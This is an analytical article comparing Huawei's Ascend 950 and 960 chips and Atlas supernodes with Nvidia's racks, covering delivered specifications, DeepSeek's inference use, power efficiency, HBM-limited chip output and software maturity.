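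Nvidia's NVL576 may not arrive on time. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia was having trouble making a large circuit board for Kyber, its next, denser rack. According to 龙, the same report said that the NVL576 could also be late or ship only in small numbers, and that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of its next chip. Nvidia denied the Kyber delay, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Levi Li, 2026). Days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of machines based on Vera Rubin, the generation of the current NVL72, but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Epoch AI now expects the NVL576 in 2028. If Huawei builds a full Atlas 950, it could therefore stay ahead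 of Nvidia's largest scale-up domain for longer than the original schedules suggested.

Xu compared the SuperCluster with Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which he called the world's largest computing cluster. He claimed that the SuperCluster would have 2.5 times as many processors and 1.3 times the computing power. These ratios imply that Colossus had about 210,000 GPUs, each nearly twice as fast as an Ascend 950DT and roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

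Xu compared a cluster planned for late 2026 with xAI's existing Colossus, which the newer Colossus 2 has since overtaken. Huawei has not reported a finished Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Epoch AI estimates about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips for 2026, too few to fill one SuperCluster.

### What Huawei has delivered

In March 2026 Huawei still planned the commercial rollout of the Atlas 950 for the fourth quarter, according to Techzine. It beat that date, but with a smaller version. 凤凰网's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) reported that on 17 July Huawei showed an Atlas 950 at the World AI Conference with 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips, an eighth of the 8,192 that Huawei gave as the maximum. Huawei put the machine's peak performance at 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and its round-trip delay at 3 microseconds. Xu's keynote had given a shorter delay of 2.1 microseconds, which may have been one way.

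Huawei also advertised 256 TB of shared memory. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) describes this more exactly as a virtual address space, the range of memory locations that programs can refer to. A full 8,192-chip machine would have several times that much HBM, so Huawei would need to enlarge the address space before any chip could address all of the HBM.

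The Huawei product page offers configurations of 64 or 1,024 chips. For each 64-chip cabinet it lists 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8 and 96 GB of HBM per chip, where Xu had promised 64 PFLOPS and 144 GB. The table multiplies the listed figures up to 1,024 and 8,192 chips and sets them beside one current NVL72 rack:

| | 8,192 chips, as announced | 8,192 chips, as listed | 1,024 chips, as listed | One Nvidia NVL72 |
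|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 7.5 EFLOPS | 0.94 EFLOPS | 1.26 EFLOPS |
| FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 14.6 EFLOPS | 1.8 EFLOPS | 3.6 EFLOPS |
| BF16 | Not given | 4.0 EFLOPS | 0.50 EFLOPS | 0.29 EFLOPS |
| HBM | 1,152 TB | 768 TB | 96 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 33 PB/s | 33 PB/s | 4.1 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 16.3 PB/s | 13.8 PB/s | 1.7 PB/s | 0.22 PB/s |

At full size, a system built from the listed chips would have about 6% less FP8 computing power and a third less memory than announced. The reduction in size makes a much larger difference. The 1,024-chip system has only three quarters of the FP8 computing power of the single Nvidia rack that Xu said the Atlas 950 would beat by 6.7 times. It still leads the rack in BF16 computing power and in memory, with more than four times the HBM capacity and almost three times the HBM bandwidth.

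Huawei has not explained the lower figures per chip. Shan and Patel (2026) offer a likely reason in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They found many versions of the Ascend 950, with different core counts and memory stacks. Only a fraction of the processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

A 1,024-chip system would have the technical advantage of avoiding the low-bandwidth links between groups, because it is the size of a single group in the UB-Mesh paper.

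TechNode reported from Huawei Connect that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use by mid-September 2026. Huawei gave a count of its older 384-chip machines but not of the Ascend 950 supernodes. Its cloud division planned to start renting out 1,024-chip systems in China on 30 September and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei also offers the air-cooled Atlas 850E, which connects up to 96 chips, for existing data centres without liquid cooling.

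Huawei has met Xu's date for the product, but in early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the quarter he had named, there was still no public sign of a working version of the 8,192-chip system he described.

### DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950

The best evidence that the new chips do useful work comes from DeepSeek, a customer. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

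Much of that speed comes from caching, in which the system reuses work from earlier requests. DeepSeek found 97.2% of the input tokens in its cache, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request on average. Each chip handled 26,000 new tokens per second in prefill when fully loaded. Counting cached tokens raises this to 930,000, but that figure mostly reflects the cache rather than the chip's own speed. DeepSeek calculated that each chip would bring in about 118 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices.

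DeepSeek's figures show that the Ascend 950DT can run a commercial service at good speed, but they are weak evidence of how very large supernodes perform. DeepSeek gave the machine type as "950DT-PC16 UBL128", which may refer to a group of 128 chips. Serving many separate users is also easier to divide among small groups of chips than training a large model is. Ascend chips have a worse record in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

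### The Atlas 960E and the missing 15,488-chip machine

Huawei's next supernode is also smaller than the one Xu announced. David Wang, then the rotating chairman, unveiled the Atlas 960E SuperPoD at Huawei Connect in September 2026 (McCallion, 2026, *Infrastructure and agents take center stage at Huawei Connect 2026*). It has up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and a peak of 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 in FP4, according to newswit's copy of Huawei's press release, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). That matches the computing power Xu promised for the full Atlas 950, with half as many chips. TechNode lists 1 PB of HBM for the 960E, slightly less than the Atlas 950's 1,152 TB, though Huawei may have rounded the figure.

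Near-packaged optics (NPO) places the parts that turn electrical signals into light close to the processor or switch chip, instead of in plug-in modules at the edge of the equipment. Huawei said that 5,500 of its new optical units do the work of 48,000 ordinary modules. It also said they double the time the system runs without a fault and bring its availability to 99.8%. These are Huawei's own figures for a machine whose main chip is not yet on sale.

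Xu had promised the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but Huawei now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third. Huawei has also kept its target of a million chips. It says it can connect 512,000 chips by linking Atlas 960E systems through two layers of switches, and up to a million with a more elaborate layout. A cluster of 512,000 would need 125 of these SuperPoDs, so more of its traffic would have to use the slower network between them than if each SuperPoD had 15,488 chips.

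It is unclear whether Huawei still intends to build the 15,488-chip version. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, reported it as a new launch in September 2026, with the same 220 cabinets and 2,200 square metres that Xu had given a year earlier. Huawei's press release for that event describes only the 4,096-chip Atlas 960E. Epoch AI still lists the larger machine for the fourth quarter of 2027, and the "E" in the new name could distinguish it from another model. But Huawei has not confirmed that date since it moved the chip's release forward, and it has yet to show a supernode of even 8,192 chips.

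## The costs in power, efficiency and scarce chips

A machine made of many weaker chips needs more electricity for the same work. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that the Atlas 900 A3 draws 559 kW and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 draws 145 kW. That is 1.87 watts per TFLOPS (a trillion operations per second) of peak BF16 computing for Huawei and 0.81 for Nvidia, a ratio of 2.3. Patel and colleagues put this ratio at 2.6 in their subtitle and 2.5 in their text. They also put Huawei's total power at 4.1 times Nvidia's, but the figures above give 3.9.

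The Huawei system draws about 1.5 kW per chip, counting everything in the cabinets, compared with 2 kW for Nvidia's. It is still less efficient, because each Huawei chip does less than a third as much arithmetic as an Nvidia chip.

The Huawei machine uses more power per operation partly because its chips are made on an older process node. Its network also adds to the power use. The chips are spread over 16 racks, too far apart for copper, so the machine needs 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, which all use power to convert signals between electricity and light. Nvidia keeps its 72 GPUs in one rack and connects them with copper. The optics are probably the smaller cause. Even at 10 watts each, a generous estimate for modules of this speed, they would use 69 kW, an eighth of the machine's total. Without them, it would still need twice as much power per operation as Nvidia's.

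The penalty is smaller for memory. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei needs 1.9 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of capacity. Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so the system is better suited to decode than to training.

### Whether China can supply the electricity

Patel and colleagues did not think the extra power would hold Huawei back, because China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Recent grid figures support this view. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity from 2026 to 2030, or 300 GW a year.

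Huawei's chips would use very little of this new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. At the Atlas 900 A3's 1.46 kW per chip, they would draw about 2.2 GW. Two thirds of the planned capacity is renewable, and wind and solar plants usually produce well below their maximum. Even if the new plants averaged a fifth of their rated output, Huawei's chips would use less than 4% of the power from one year's additions.

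China's lower electricity prices only partly offset the higher power use. Industrial electricity there is about 30% cheaper than in the United States, according to Bank of America figures in The Daily Star, so a machine that uses 2.3 times the power per operation still costs about 1.6 times as much in electricity.

Huawei can afford the extra electricity because it is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion, with 170 MW of power for computing equipment. At an assumed 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running that equipment at full power for a year would cost about $149 million, excluding cooling. Spread over five years, the capital cost is $1.28 billion a year, more than eight times as much.

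There are also local power shortages that don't show up in national totals. Most Chinese data centres are in or near large eastern cities that have trouble supplying power and restrict new sites, Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies said in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. Hove added that provinces run the grid largely separately, so surplus power in the west does not flow freely to the east. Wang Zesen, a researcher at a State Grid subsidiary, told Global Neighbours that the main difficulty for the grid is the load at any given second, not the energy used over a year.

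These problems affect where Huawei can put its machines more than whether it can run them. Chinese buyers wait 48 weeks for a transformer, compared with 143 weeks for American buyers, according to Flowers and Thompson in *Powering China’s data centres*. China can therefore also connect new sites faster. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* argues that competition between local governments has left many Chinese data centres idle. If so, having power and buildings does not guarantee useful computing.

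### The Atlas 950 and Nvidia's Rubin rack

Huawei lists power use of about 100 kW for each 64-chip compute cabinet of the Atlas 950, so the 128 compute cabinets in a full system would need up to 12.8 MW. If the other 32 cabinets also drew 100 kW each, the total would be 16 MW.

Epoch AI's data on the Inner Mongolia site suggest a figure in between. Epoch expects a future building there to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips and add 135 MW, or 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, a system of 8,192 chips would need 14.6 MW. A SuperCluster of 64 such systems would need over 900 MW, more than five times what the whole site uses now.

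Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, draws between 190 and 230 kW depending on its power setting, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. Nvidia gives its FP8 peak as 1,260 PFLOPS. Power per unit of FP8 computing is then:

- **Atlas 950 compute cabinet:** 100 kW ÷ 58.8 PFLOPS = 1.70 watts per TFLOPS
- **Vera Rubin NVL72:** 190 to 230 kW ÷ 1,260 PFLOPS = 0.15 to 0.18 watts per TFLOPS

Huawei needs 9 to 11 times as much power for the same peak performance. This ratio is calculated from rated power, not measured, and it slightly favours Huawei because the Nvidia rack's figure includes its switches. The same method gives the other figures in the right-hand column below. The left-hand column comes from estimates by Patel and colleagues.

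| Power per unit of | Atlas 900 A3 relative to GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 relative to Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 computing | 2.3 times | 4.0–4.9 times |
| FP8 computing | No FP8 on the Huawei chip | 9.3–11.3 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.9 times | 2.4–2.9 times |
| HBM capacity | 1.2 times | 1.5–1.8 times |

Huawei's disadvantage has grown on every measure that allows a comparison. The Atlas 950 is less efficient in BF16 than its predecessor, using 3.2 watts per TFLOPS, because each chip does less BF16 arithmetic per second and draws slightly more power.

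Nvidia's figures for a whole site lead to a similar result. It gives 700 EFLOPS in FP8 for a 100 MW data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At that ratio, 12.8 MW would provide 90 EFLOPS, about 12 times as much as the full Atlas 950 would provide at its chips' listed performance.

A gap of this size matters most outside China. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes even the older machine's power use as viable in China but a big hurdle in regions with expensive energy or strict carbon targets. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's newest rack also has less reason to care about the gap.

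### What near-packaged optics save

Huawei designed the Atlas 960E with near-packaged optics to reduce the power that optics use. An electrical signal weakens as it crosses the circuit board to a plug-in module, so the electronics need extra power to drive and restore it. Near-packaged optics shorten that path to a few centimetres.

Huawei's new Hi-ONE units each carry 7.2 terabits per second, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), which reproduces company text. The 5,500 units have a combined capacity of 39,600 terabits per second, close to the 38,400 of the 48,000 modules they replace. Huawei said the change saves over 550 kW. That is over 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips.

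This saving is useful but small compared with the gap to Nvidia. An Atlas 950 compute cabinet uses about 1,560 watts per chip, so 134 watts would be less than 9% of that. The saving is also relative to an Atlas 960E with ordinary modules, not to the Atlas 950. Newswit's copy of Huawei's press release gives no total power for the new machine.

The Ascend 960 chip will have twice the FP8 computing power of the 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make both on the same process node, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them. More silicon usually means more power per chip, so efficiency should improve less than performance.

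### How many chips Huawei can make

A better network can get more work out of each chip, but it cannot supply more chips. Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit on Huawei's output and builds its estimate for 2026 by adding up Huawei's sources of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
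| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** |

The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before US controls took effect, and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Earlier chips used 7.6 million of these, allowing for packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 chips, at eight stacks per chip and with a fifth lost in packaging. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 chips.

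Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative because it infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. These estimates affect the total less than the 950PR does. The total matches the 1.5 million chips The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, by the same estimate. Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. Huawei's come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The share is no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. A week after Huawei had brought forward the Ascend 960, Somala and Bye (2026) still put the gap at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

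The Atlas 950 needs the 950DT, which makes up only about a fifth of Huawei's output. The estimated 320,000 chips would fill 39 SuperPoDs, or 61% of the 524,288 places in one SuperCluster. That estimate assumes 96 GB of memory per chip, following Epoch AI. The same amount of memory would be enough for only about 213,000 chips at the 144 GB Xu announced in his keynote. Scarce HBM may be another reason the product page lists less memory than he announced.

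The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese HBM production is growing quickly, and Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over those years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 to 9 times. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

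The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic still, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's main estimate, but close to its estimate for chips made with Chinese HBM alone, which puts Huawei nearly 200 times behind in 2026.

In September 2026, Huawei shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

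### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the power of the computing equipment Huawei has assembled at its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, then calculated the equipment's power from an estimate of how much heat those units could remove. Visible vapour and moving fans showed which buildings were running.

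Cottier and Bye estimate that three operating buildings at Horinger hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of that capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

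Figures from Horinger also help show whether power or chips would stop China from matching Nvidia's output. The site uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW for each. At this efficiency, running the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship in 2026 would take 48 GW. Epoch AI's projection for the site with the Ascend 950DT implies 84 GW for the same computing capacity. Over a year, these loads would use 4% to 7% as much electricity as China generated in 2025. That is a huge load to connect, but China could plausibly build the power supply within a few years, while it has no comparable way to obtain the chips.

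### Less mature software

All these comparisons use peak performance. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real output is lower still because its programming platform, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Software divides a job among chips and keeps them busy while data moves, so it can have a large effect on output even when the hardware is identical. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one program and 9,228 with another.

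In an earlier article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's trouble with training on Ascend delayed its next model.

Huawei replies that CANN has passed a turning point. According to Caijing, developers outside the company now make up 61% of contributors, more than 5,200 developers are active each month, and developers have trained over 40 models from scratch on Ascend. PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework, now offers direct installation for Ascend. These figures suggest growing use but do not measure how efficiently the software runs.

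Huawei has also changed the hardware. The Ascend 950 supports the execution model CUDA is built on, which should make the chip easier to program, and Huawei used some of the area on a smaller die to include this support. Epoch AI sees a realistic way for CANN to improve. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to tune their code for Ascend and report its faults to Huawei.

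### More favourable judgements

Forrester concluded that Huawei had "turned a weakness into dominance" by linking five times as many chips, and that anyone deploying a very large model should seriously consider CloudMatrix where it was available. It also reported that each Ascend 910C processed more tokens per second than an Nvidia H100 on similar work. But Forrester put the 910C's performance 33% below Blackwell's, and the chip's peak BF16 performance is about 69% lower, so Forrester probably underestimated the gap that the network has to compensate for.

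The commentator Leon Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that analysts should judge Huawei by what its whole systems can do, because China may not need to match Nvidia chip for chip. This is a fair objection to comparisons of single chips, but it does not apply to Epoch AI's estimate of total output, which already counts every chip Huawei makes.

Huawei has a stronger case on the price of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip offers 3.4 times as much FP4 computing per dollar, but the two offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei could therefore compete on purchase price for decode, if it can make enough chips.

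Huawei bases its case for supernodes on higher utilisation. David Wang said that, in the company's simulations, building a 100,000-chip cluster from 4,096-chip supernodes instead of eight-chip servers improves utilisation 2.75-fold. That is more than the 1.75-fold gain implied by Yang Chaobin's figures, and Caijing's text does not explain the difference. Either gain would be valuable, but both figures compare one Huawei design with another, so they don't show how far Huawei would narrow the 25-fold gap in output with Nvidia.

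In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that the first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. Phone chips draw perhaps 10 watts, whereas an Ascend chip draws hundreds, so removing heat from the stack will be much harder. Ascend dies are also larger, which makes them more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate at which 70% of phone dies work would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. It does not expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030.
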